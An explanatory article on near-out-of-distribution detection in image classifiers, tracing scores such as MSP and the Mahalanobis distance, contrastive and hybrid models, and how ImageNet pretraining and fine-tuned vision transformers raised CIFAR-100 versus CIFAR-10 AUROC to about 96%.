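# Large-scale pretraining and near-out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

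## What is near-OOD detection, and how was it done before pretraining?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a machine-learning model was trained on. Image classifiers need it because they assign probabilities only to those classes. A classifier for ten kinds of object computes ten numbers for each picture, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 100%. A network trained only on animals and vehicles therefore labels a picture of an orange as one of those, such as a frog or a truck.

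The top probability can still be high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. They worried that a medical model could keep issuing confident diagnoses for cases it should flag for a doctor. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the field's name and with starting the practice of repurposing existing image datasets to test detectors.

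An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows one of the classes the classifier was trained to recognise, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Image quality does not affect this. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a benchmark that runs many detectors on common tests, points out that a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog. A detector uses the classifier to compute an anomaly score S(x) for each image x, and flags the image as OOD when S(x) reaches a chosen threshold. Most of the research concerns how to compute S, or how to train the network it is computed from.

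### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the meaning of "near"

Much of this research uses two collections of small colour pictures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. The classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has a hundred narrower classes, including leopard, rabbit, bus, pickup truck, oak tree and orange. No class appears in both collections, so either one can supply the OOD images for a classifier trained on the other. "CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10" means that the network trains on CIFAR-100 and the detector must flag images from CIFAR-10. Scores differ a good deal between the two directions.

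This is a near-OOD task because the unknown classes closely resemble known ones. A network that can tell a bus from a pickup truck has learned features that respond to wheels and windscreens, which CIFAR-10 trucks also have. Similarly, a leopard has much in common with the cats a CIFAR-10 network was trained on. The usual far-OOD task uses Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a set of photographed digits, which share almost nothing with animals and vehicles.

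Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that near-OOD inputs are also the ones a deployed system meets more often. A diagnostic system will see many patients with unusual combinations of disease, and only rarely the output of a completely broken sensor. They also proposed a way to measure nearness, the confusion log probability (CLP). They trained five networks on the ID and OOD classes together, in fact on 486 classes from five datasets, and then gave those networks fresh OOD images. If $c_k(x)$ is the average probability that the five networks assign to class $k$ for image $x$, the CLP of a set of OOD images $D$ is

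$$\mathrm{CLP}(D)=\log\Big(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{k\in \mathrm{ID}} c_k(x)\Big).$$

The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the networks mistakenly assign to ID classes. The closer the CLP is to zero, the more the networks confuse the two sets and the nearer the pair. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, leopards have a CLP of −1.93, which means the networks put about 14.5% of the probability on CIFAR-10 classes even though leopard was one of their training classes. Oak trees have a CLP of −5.34, or about half a percent. Class by class, CLP ranges from −4.5 to −2.6 for CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 and from −12.1 to −7.6 for CIFAR-10 versus SVHN. CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 includes both near and far classes, with values from −7.4 to −0.8. CLP reflects visual similarity more than meaning. When Winkens and colleagues grouped all the classes by mutual confusion, apples and oranges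 ended up closer to SVHN's house numbers than to the other CIFAR classes.

CLP values are not directly comparable across papers. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, calculated CLP with three smaller networks and for one ID class at a time. Their values ranged from −7.74 to −4.94 for CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 and from −4.80 to −3.53 for the reverse pair, so the first pair looks further apart. Much of this difference is probably arithmetic, because the confusion is divided among a hundred ID classes instead of ten. Both calculations still put house numbers broadly further away than the other CIFAR set.

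### How to read the scores

The standard measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID image, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

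An AUROC of 85% thus means that the detector puts about one pair in seven in the wrong order. For comparison, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tried the CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 task themselves in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They picked out the CIFAR-10 images from a random mixture and estimated their AUROC at 96%. Their task was easier than the network's because they had only ten classes to remember, and they do not claim that 96% is the best a person could do.

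AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but less informative about how a detector will perform in use. It also doesn't account for how rare OOD images are. If one image in a thousand is OOD, a detector with a very good AUROC may still raise mostly false alarms.

Many papers therefore add FPR95, the error rate on one group when the threshold catches 95% of the other, but they disagree about which group is which. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD images and report the share of ID images wrongly flagged. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) sets it so that 95% of ID images pass, and *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) also reports the share of OOD images wrongly accepted. The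 five scores above show how much this choice can matter, though with so few images we have to use 100% in place of 95%. Catching both OOD images requires a threshold of 0.5, which also flags one of the three ID images, an error of 33%. Passing all three ID images requires a threshold above 0.6, which misses one of the two OOD images, an error of 50%. Winkens and colleagues define FPR95 as the chance that an OOD image is *correctly* identified, yet mark lower values as better.

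### Two simple scores

The baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). If $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $c$, the anomaly score is

$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)=-\max_c\, p(c\mid x).$$

MSP relies on confidence tending to be lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, even if it is high on both. The digit network gave pure noise a confidence of 91%, but MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90% because real digits usually scored even higher. The weakness of MSP is that softmax only compares the known classes with one another. An image can be far from everything in the training set and still get a high top probability because it is well to one side of the boundary between "cat" and "truck".

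The Mahalanobis score looks one step earlier, at the network's features: the list of numbers $f(x)$ that enters the last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector of each class over its $N_c$ training images, and one covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that records how the features vary around those averages over all $N$ images:

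$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i),\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}.$$

The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of that variation:

$$S_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

The inverse matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images hardly vary. The formula treats each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance lead to exactly the kind of probabilities softmax produces. But softmax probabilities do not require Gaussian features, and Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be distributed this way. In support, they found that assigning each image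 to the class with the nearest average was as accurate as the softmax classifier.

In their tests on CIFAR-10 versus SVHN, MSP reached 89.9% and the plain Mahalanobis score reached 93.9%. Two additions raised the Mahalanobis result to 99.1%. The first slightly changes each image before scoring to move it closer to its nearest class. The second combines scores from several layers of the network, using weights fitted on validation images.

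### Detectors built for the task

MSP and the Mahalanobis score are post-hoc scores, meaning that they use a trained network without changing it. ODIN, another post-hoc detector, was introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It also uses the softmax probability, but divides the network's outputs by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. It also changes each image slightly to raise its top probability. This change can affect ID images more strongly than OOD ones, which widens the gap between their scores. Lee and colleagues object that ODIN's settings were tuned on OOD examples, which are often unavailable in advance. Another post-hoc method used Gram matrices, which record which features occur together, at several depths of the network.

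Another approach replaced the classifier with a generative model, which learns the probability distribution of the training images. An image to which the model assigns a low probability should then be OOD. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that this fails on an easy case, in which models trained on CIFAR-10 could assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper interprets this to mean that the models it tested had captured low-level statistics of the pixels but little of what the pictures show. If so, this approach was never promising for near-OOD images, whose low-level statistics hardly differ from those of ID images.

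Outlier exposure trains the network on examples of what to reject. Hendrycks and colleagues took CIFAR classifiers and trained them further with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. They kept the usual objective for the ordinary training images and added a term, with half the weight, that rewarded the network for spreading its probability evenly over all classes on the outliers. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, the average AUROC of MSP over a range of OOD test sets rose from 73.1% to 87.9%, and FPR95 (here the rate of false alarms on ID images when 95% of OOD images are caught) fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. The gain did not extend to the hardest OOD set, CIFAR-10, where outlier exposure reached an AUROC of only 75.7%.

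Winkens and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the features a classifier learns. Training encourages it to learn only what it needs to separate its own classes, and the features it leaves out may be the ones that distinguish a new class. They illustrated this with two-dimensional points whose first coordinate alone separates the two known classes. A network trained only to classify can drop the second coordinate, which makes an OOD group that differs only there hard to detect (AUROC 0.67). Their solution was contrastive training, a self-supervised method, meaning one that learns from images without labels. It makes two altered copies of every image by random cropping, flipping and colour changes, then trains the network to give the two copies similar features and to push the features of all other images away, including those of the same class. In the toy example, this raised the AUROC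 to 1.00.

On real images, Winkens and colleagues trained the network for 1,000 rounds with the contrastive objective alone, then for 100 or 200 rounds with the contrastive and classification objectives together. They scored images with a variant of the Mahalanobis score that uses a separate covariance matrix for each class. They also used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100% and so keeps each class in a tighter cluster. On CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, the network reached 63.9% without contrastive training or label smoothing, 72.1% with contrastive training alone, 74.1% with label smoothing alone, and 78.3% with both.

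That is well above their own baseline but only slightly above other published results, which had already reached 77.1% with MSP. The gain also depended on a network three times as wide as usual; at normal width the score was 74.2%. Their FPR95 on the pair was 81.8%, so a threshold that correctly identifies 95% of one group misclassifies about four-fifths of the other, whichever definition of FPR95 is used. Their CIFAR-10 network's worst errors were classifying pickup trucks, buses and streetcars as automobiles or trucks, and a picture of cattle as a dog.

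Contrastive training also needed labels to do well on near-OOD pairs. Keshtmand and colleagues compared contrastive training without labels to ordinary classification, using the Mahalanobis score for both. The unlabelled version was slightly better on CIFAR-10 versus SVHN (90.8% against 89.1%) but much worse on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 (61.4% against 73.1%). A labelled version, trained to give images of the same class similar representations, scored 74.6% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) introduced another contrastive detector, which also contrasts an image with strongly altered versions of itself.

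### The 85% record

The best result on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 came from a model that combined a classifier with a generative model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, named it OpenHybrid. An encoder turns the image into a list of 512 features $z$, and two branches share those features. One is an ordinary classifier. The other is a flow, an invertible network $g$ that maps the features onto a simple distribution $p_0$, such as a standard Gaussian. Because the mapping is invertible, the density of the features follows exactly from

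$$\log p(z)=\log p_0\big(g(z)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The second term corrects for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes space around $z$. An image with low density counts as OOD, and any other image goes to the classifier. Training minimises the equally weighted sum of the classification error and the negative log-density, so both objectives shape the encoder.

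OpenHybrid scored 85.6% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 and 95.1% in the reverse direction. On CIFAR-10 versus SVHN, where generative models working on pixels had failed, it reached 99.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learned features suit the flow's simple target distribution better than raw images do, but say they cannot prove it. In a test with six CIFAR-10 classes as known and four as unknown, joint training gave an F-score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken detections) of 0.865, against 0.791 when they trained the encoder first and then froze it.

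The table gives AUROC in percent. The OpenHybrid row comes from the OpenHybrid paper, and the other rows come from a comparison compiled by Winkens and colleagues. They describe their 78.3% as a new best result, but they mention OpenHybrid only as concurrent work and leave it out of the comparison.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 versus SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
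| MSP | 77.1 | 86.4 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 77.2 | 85.8 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.5 | 88.2 | 99.1 |
| Gram matrices | 67.9 | 79.0 | 99.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 75.7 | 93.3 | 98.4 |
| Contrastive training | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 |
| OpenHybrid | 85.6 | 95.1 | 99.8 |

The networks differ from row to row, so small differences mean little, but network differences are less likely to explain the pattern across columns. On house numbers, the share of misranked pairs fell from about 10% to well under 1%. On the near pair, every method except OpenHybrid scored at most about a point above the 2016 baseline, and the Gram matrices scored worst, though they were among the best on house numbers. Part of the gap comes from the training set, because the far column uses CIFAR-10 networks and a hundred classes are harder to model than ten. Most of the gap has another cause, since Fort and colleagues put the best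 results on CIFAR-100 versus SVHN close to 99% too, compared with 85% for CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10.

### Features from a larger dataset

Nearly all of these detectors took their features from the 50,000 training images of one CIFAR set. Outlier exposure drew on a larger collection, but only as a supply of things to reject. Pretraining uses a large collection differently. The network first trains on a big general dataset, and only afterwards on the target classes. The usual choices are ImageNet-1k, a labelled photo collection with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k, with about 21,000. (The long first stage in the work of Winkens and colleagues was not pretraining in this sense, since it used the same CIFAR images.)

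Researchers can adapt a pretrained network to a new task in several ways. Fine-tuning trains the whole network further on the target classes. Linear probing trains only a new last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the existing features for each class. A detector can also use frozen features without training the network further, for instance by computing Mahalanobis distances directly from the network's outputs.

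Most of the networks behind the table were convolutional, so they built up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then use an operation called attention to update every patch with information from all the others, in proportions computed from the patches' content. A fine-tuned ViT with the Mahalanobis score reached 96% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 in 2021, but the first tests of pretraining for OOD detection used older convolutional networks.

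## What did pretraining change in the first tests of 2019 and 2020?

The first tests of pretraining for OOD detection grew out of an argument about whether pretraining was useful at all. By 2018, most computer-vision systems started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compared such networks with ones that started from random weights. The networks had to locate every object in photos from COCO, which has about 118,000 training images, and were scored by average precision, where higher is better. On a standard training schedule, a 50-layer network scored 40.3 with pretraining and 36.8 without. When trained three times as long, it scored 41.1 with pretraining and 41.3 without.

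Kaiming He and colleagues explained that a network starting from random weights must first learn to recognise edges and textures, which a pretrained network already does. The randomly initialised network can catch up given enough time and data. The two kinds of network scored almost the same when trained on 10,000 photos (26.0 and 25.9), but with 1,000 photos the pretrained one scored much higher (9.9 against 3.5). The researchers concluded that ImageNet pretraining speeds up training but does not necessarily make the final network more accurate.

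In 2021 the same three researchers and three colleagues again found that pretraining on ImageNet labels gave no benefit on COCO (Li, Xie and colleagues, *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*). A pretrained network scored 49.3, and one trained from scratch scored 50.7. Pretraining without labels, by hiding parts of each image and having the network fill them in, raised the score to 53.3.

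### The 2019 image experiments

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) argued in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that pretraining improves robustness and uncertainty estimates, even though it may do little for accuracy. They tested how well networks cope with deliberately manipulated images, wrong training labels and unbalanced classes, how closely the networks' confidence matches their accuracy, and how well they detect OOD inputs.

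The OOD detection tests used a 40-2 Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with 40 layers and twice the usual width. One version was trained from scratch on the target classes for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The other was trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1k, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and then all its layers were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 10 epochs. The third target was Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. For this target, the pretraining images were enlarged to match, the 200 classes were removed from the pretraining data, and fine-tuning lasted 20 epochs. The tests scored every image with MSP and averaged the results over five runs.

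Pretraining raised the mean AUROC from 91.5% to 94.5% for CIFAR-10, from 69.4% to 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and from 71.8% to 73.9% for Tiny ImageNet. Each figure is an average over eight OOD sets, most of them nothing like the known classes. The appendix gives the result for each set. In the table, each cell gives the AUROC from scratch, then the AUROC with pretraining, both in percent. Rademacher noise randomly sets each pixel value to one of two extremes, blobs are artificial blurred shapes, and Places365 and LSUN are collections of scene photos.

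| OOD set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.2 → 96.7 | 48.8 → 96.5 | 49.4 → 67.4 |
| Rademacher noise | 97.5 → 97.6 | 52.3 → 98.8 | 70.7 → 75.0 |
| Blobs | 94.7 → 97.2 | 85.9 → 89.6 | 76.2 → 69.5 |
| Textures | 88.3 → 93.7 | 73.5 → 79.7 | 68.7 → 72.4 |
| SVHN | 91.8 → 95.7 | 74.5 → 79.6 | 86.6 → 89.1 |
| Places365 | 87.4 → 91.0 | 74.1 → 74.6 | 76.8 → 74.6 |
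| LSUN | 88.7 → 93.7 | 70.5 → 70.9 | 73.2 → 71.6 |
| Other object classes | 87.1 → 90.7 (CIFAR-100) | 75.5 → 75.3 (CIFAR-10) | 72.7 → 71.7 (ImageNet-21k without the ImageNet-1k classes) |
| Mean | 91.5 → 94.5 | 69.4 → 83.1 | 71.8 → 73.9 |

The large gain for CIFAR-100 comes mostly from the tests on random noise. The network trained from scratch was about as confident on noise as on real pictures, and pretraining corrected this. Without the two noise sets, the mean rises only from 75.7% to 78.3%. For Tiny ImageNet, removing only the Gaussian noise set turns the gain into a slight loss (75.0% to 74.8%). For CIFAR-10, by contrast, both networks handled noise well, and the improvement came from photographs.

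In the 2019 experiments, pretraining made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, the harder direction of a near-OOD test. The AUROC went from 75.5% to 75.3%, while the area under the precision-recall curve, reported in the same appendix, rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The reverse pair improved by 3.6 points. The headline average of 83.1% does not show the lack of improvement in the harder direction.

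MSP may be part of the reason, since it only compares the known classes with one another, a limitation that *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also criticises. A CIFAR-100 network that has learned excellent features for vehicles may classify a CIFAR-10 truck as a pickup truck with high confidence. But this cannot be the whole reason, because detection with MSP did improve for CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100.

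*Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) compared training from scratch with fine-tuning an ImageNet network on five varied datasets, averaging results over four OOD sets for each. Fine-tuning gave a significantly higher AUROC for every dataset and every detection method, and in several cases the increase was much larger than in the 2019 tests. Classification accuracy also improved a great deal where there were few training images, which agrees with what He and colleagues found on small samples of COCO.

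### The advice to test with pretraining

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that anyone who proposes a new robustness method should test it on pretrained networks. Their best evidence came from experiments with wrong labels. One method, Forward correction, estimates how often each label is wrong and trains a classifier that allows for it. They measured error on CIFAR-100 across eleven levels of label corruption. Forward correction reduced the error of a network trained from scratch from 55.4% to 52.6%, but raised that of a pretrained network from 39.1% to 42.8%. A researcher who tested only networks trained from scratch would have recommended a method that does harm in practice, since people who build real systems usually start from a pretrained network.

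The other experiments also favoured pretraining. Accuracy on manipulated CIFAR-10 images rose from 45.8% to 57.4% when pretraining also included manipulated images. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell by about half or more on all three datasets, including a drop from 13.3% to 3.6% on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues also repeated some of their robustness tests without the ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10.

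The evidence that pretraining helps was weaker for OOD detection, because the paper only compared MSP with and without pretraining. It did not report whether pretraining beat a purpose-built detector, or whether such a detector still helped a pretrained network. Its OOD sets came from the earlier work on outlier exposure, which had reached an average of 87.9% for CIFAR-100, compared with 83.1% from pretraining. This comparison is rough, since the two papers' baselines differ by almost four points.

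### Text classifiers in 2020

Pretraining had a much clearer effect on text classifiers. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on SST-2, a set of short film reviews labelled positive or negative. They then tested the classifiers on text from five other collections: newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), image captions (Multi30K), sentences from a translation dataset (WMT16), and sentence pairs from two tests of logical inference (RTE and SNLI). The anomaly score was again MSP.

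The older models ranged from a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, to convolutional networks and LSTMs, which process text word by word. All but the bag-of-words model used pretrained word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), either word2vec or GloVe. The newer models were BERT and its relatives DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which are transformers. Their pretraining covered the whole network, not just the word vectors, and used large amounts of unlabelled text. They were then fine-tuned on the reviews.

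The table shows selected results, averaged over the five OOD sets. The false-alarm rate is the share of film reviews wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD texts. A detector that guesses at random would have a rate of 95%.

| Classifier | False-alarm rate (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 63.1 | 72.5 |
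| DistilBERT | 42.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT Base | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 43.0 | 88.7 |

Many of the older models performed near chance, and some did worse. On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model had a false-alarm rate of 100% and an AUROC of 17%, so it was usually more confident on posts about motorcycles and computer hardware than on film reviews like those it had trained on. The pretrained transformers beat chance on every OOD set, but RoBERTa still had to flag 65% of the film reviews to catch 95% of the translation sentences.

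Hendrycks and colleagues call it flawed to attribute the transformers' better detection of OOD text to their higher classification accuracy, since earlier work had found that higher accuracy does not reliably close the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data, or improve OOD detection in images. Results in their appendix support this view. The LSTM with word2vec classified 87.5% of the reviews correctly and the convolutional network with GloVe only 84.8%, yet the LSTM detected OOD text at chance level and the convolutional network did much better. Accuracy may still contribute, because the transformers were the best at both tasks.

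They instead offer three partial explanations, which are the variety of the pretraining text, its quantity, and the transformers' self-supervised training. Quantity alone cannot be enough, because BERT was trained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the GloVe vectors were trained on about 840 billion.

### Later limits on the text result

All five OOD collections came from tasks other than judging film reviews. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) argues that such inputs are rare in practice because people usually know what a system is for. New classes within the same task are a more realistic and harder test. In one of the paper's experiments, with RoBERTa trained on the five most common categories of a news collection and the other 36 used as OOD, MSP reached 78.9%.

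Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, found the same difference between far and near OOD detection. When RoBERTa had to distinguish film reviews from texts from other tasks, replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis score alone raised its AUROC from 88.9% to 96.9%. But when they held out one class of a dataset and used it as OOD data, none of their methods reached 80%, and the Mahalanobis score was only one or two points better than MSP.

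Fine-tuning a language model can worsen far-OOD detection while improving near-OOD detection. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) computed Mahalanobis distances from RoBERTa's features without fine-tuning the model. The AUROC for newsgroup posts against each of seven other collections was 99% or higher, better than after fine-tuning. For new categories within one news collection, it was 55.0%, barely above chance, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 87.7%. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested the LLaMA language models without fine-tuning and found all of them nearly perfect on far-OOD text. Size helped on unfamiliar types of request from bank customers, where the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 89.6% and the largest, with 65 billion, scored 95.1%.

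Pretraining does not protect against every problem with data. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) flipped some of the labels in two sets of film reviews before training classifiers on them. The accuracy of the pretrained transformers varied more with the amount of flipping than that of the LSTMs. This result is about classification rather than OOD detection. It seems to contradict the 2019 image experiments, where pretraining made wrong labels less harmful, but those experiments compared the same network with and without pretraining, while Mishra and colleagues compared different kinds of network.

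### What remained untested on images

The 2019 image experiments did not use vision transformers, which appeared only in late 2020, or apply the Mahalanobis score to their fine-tuned networks. Both later proved important. In 2020, other researchers began to work with frozen features from pretrained image networks. But for fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, the 2019 evidence came from a single, fairly small convolutional network, pretrained on 32-pixel images and scored with MSP.

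## How did fine-tuned vision transformers reach 96% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10?

In June 2021, Fort and colleagues raised the best AUROC on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 from about 85% to 96% using existing training methods and scores. They fine-tuned a publicly available ViT, which Google had pretrained on ImageNet-21k, as an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier. They then applied MSP, introduced in 2016, and the Mahalanobis score, introduced in 2018.

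### From picture to anomaly score

Their main network was ViT-B/16, the base-sized ViT, which has 12 layers and 86.5 million parameters. It cuts an image into patches 16 pixels wide, so a CIFAR picture of 32 by 32 pixels would yield only four patches unless it were enlarged first. *OODformer* (Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2021) used the same network and enlarged each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives (224/16)² = 196 patches.

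A matrix $E$ turns each patch $x^i$ into 768 numbers. The network puts one extra learned vector, the class token, in front of the patches and adds a learned vector for each position:

$$z_0=[\,x_{\mathrm{cls}};\ x^1E;\ x^2E;\ \dots;\ x^{N}E\,]+E_{\mathrm{pos}}.$$

Attention mixes information between positions, so by the last layer the class token depends on the whole image. Its 768 numbers at that layer serve as the features $f(x)$.

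Fine-tuning replaces the pretrained network's last layer with a new one that has 100 outputs, one for each CIFAR-100 class. If $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the new layer's weights for class $c$, the classifier's probabilities are

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(w_c^{\top}f(x)+b_c\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{100}\exp\big(w_k^{\top}f(x)+b_k\big)}.$$

Training adjusts every weight in the network, including those that produce $f(x)$, to raise the probability of the correct label on the 50,000 training images. It uses no CIFAR-10 images.

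After fine-tuning, the network computes features for the training images again. Each class average $\mu_c$ comes from 500 images, and the shared 768-by-768 covariance matrix $\Sigma$ comes from all 50,000. Fort and colleagues used only the features just before the last layer and did not alter the images, leaving out the two additions that had made the original Mahalanobis detector good at detecting images of house numbers.

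The distance can detect outliers that MSP misses. Suppose that pickup trucks form a cluster in two dimensions, with features that vary by about one unit in each direction, and that a CIFAR-10 truck lands five units from the centre, on the side facing away from all other classes. Softmax gives this truck an even higher pickup-truck probability than it gives a typical pickup, so MSP accepts it. But the truck's squared distance is 25, compared with about 2 for a typical pickup.

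For this to work, the known classes must form tight clusters with unknown images outside them. Fort and colleagues plotted the features of two CIFAR-100 classes, sunflowers and turtles, together with CIFAR-10 automobiles. In a small convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-100, the two clusters overlapped and the automobiles were close to them. The pretrained ViT separated the classes well even before fine-tuning, but the automobiles' anomaly scores did not stand out. After fine-tuning, the clusters were tight and the automobiles had high scores. This example covers only three of the 110 classes, but the results on the full test sets are consistent with it.

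### The results

Each test set has 10,000 images, so the AUROC covers 100 million pairs of one CIFAR-100 image and one CIFAR-10 image. The table gives Fort and colleagues' results in percent. Accuracy is the share of ID test images that the network classifies correctly. The hybrid R50+ViT-B/16 runs a convolutional network on the image and feeds the output to the transformer. ViT-L/16 is a larger ViT with 24 layers and 307 million parameters, and the ensemble combines several ViTs.

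| Network | Task | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 | 90.95 | 91.89 | 95.53 |
| R50+ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 | 91.71 | 92.08 | 96.23 |
| ViT-L/16 | CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 | 94.73 | 94.28 | 97.98 |
| ViT ensemble | CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 | – | 95.15 | 98.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 | 98.10 | 97.68 | 98.42 |
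| R50+ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 | 98.70 | 97.75 | 98.52 |

With MSP, the baseline score from 2016, ViT-B/16 reached 91.89%, more than six points above OpenHybrid's record of 85.6%. MSP had reached 77.1% on older networks and 75.3% on the pretrained convolutional network of 2019. Switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis score added 3.6 points, so the ViT achieved nearly two-thirds of its improvement over OpenHybrid with the simplest score available. OpenHybrid's AUROC corresponds to 14.4 million pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.1 million for ViT-B/16 with MSP and 4.5 million with the Mahalanobis score.

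Detection of far-OOD images had little room left to improve. Fort and colleagues report 97.80% for the hybrid network on CIFAR-100 versus SVHN, slightly below the 99% or so that earlier detectors had reached. On the scene photos of Places365, the hybrid reached 93.95%, compared with 82% for the contrastive training of Winkens and colleagues. Scenes were therefore harder for this network to detect than CIFAR-10 images, which had been the standard hard case.

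### Repetitions by other researchers

Fort and colleagues give one figure per network for these results, without an error range. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports five new runs of the ViT-B/16 experiment. With the Mahalanobis score, the best run reached 95.23%, close to the original 95.53%, but the average was 91.13%, with a standard deviation of 7.86 points. Since the best run was only four points above the average, at least one run must have scored below 80% to produce that spread. MSP varied less, with an average of 89.02%, a standard deviation of 4.96 points and a best run of 92.50%.

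The same paper points out that Fort and colleagues do not report how they selected their runs, so the 95.53% is best read as what a good run can achieve. Someone who fine-tunes the network once may get much less. The main conclusion still holds, because the average run beat OpenHybrid with either score.

Koner and colleagues reached nearly the same result in July 2021, a month after Fort and colleagues. They reasoned that an object consists of attributes, such as a truck's wheels and windscreen, and that attention can relate those attributes wherever they appear in an image. An unknown object would stand out because some attributes are missing or appear in the wrong combination. Their detector, OODformer, fine-tunes ViT-B/16 for 50 epochs and uses the class token as its features. It flags an image if the distance to the nearest class average is too large or if the top softmax probability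 is too low, though they report the AUROC of each score separately.

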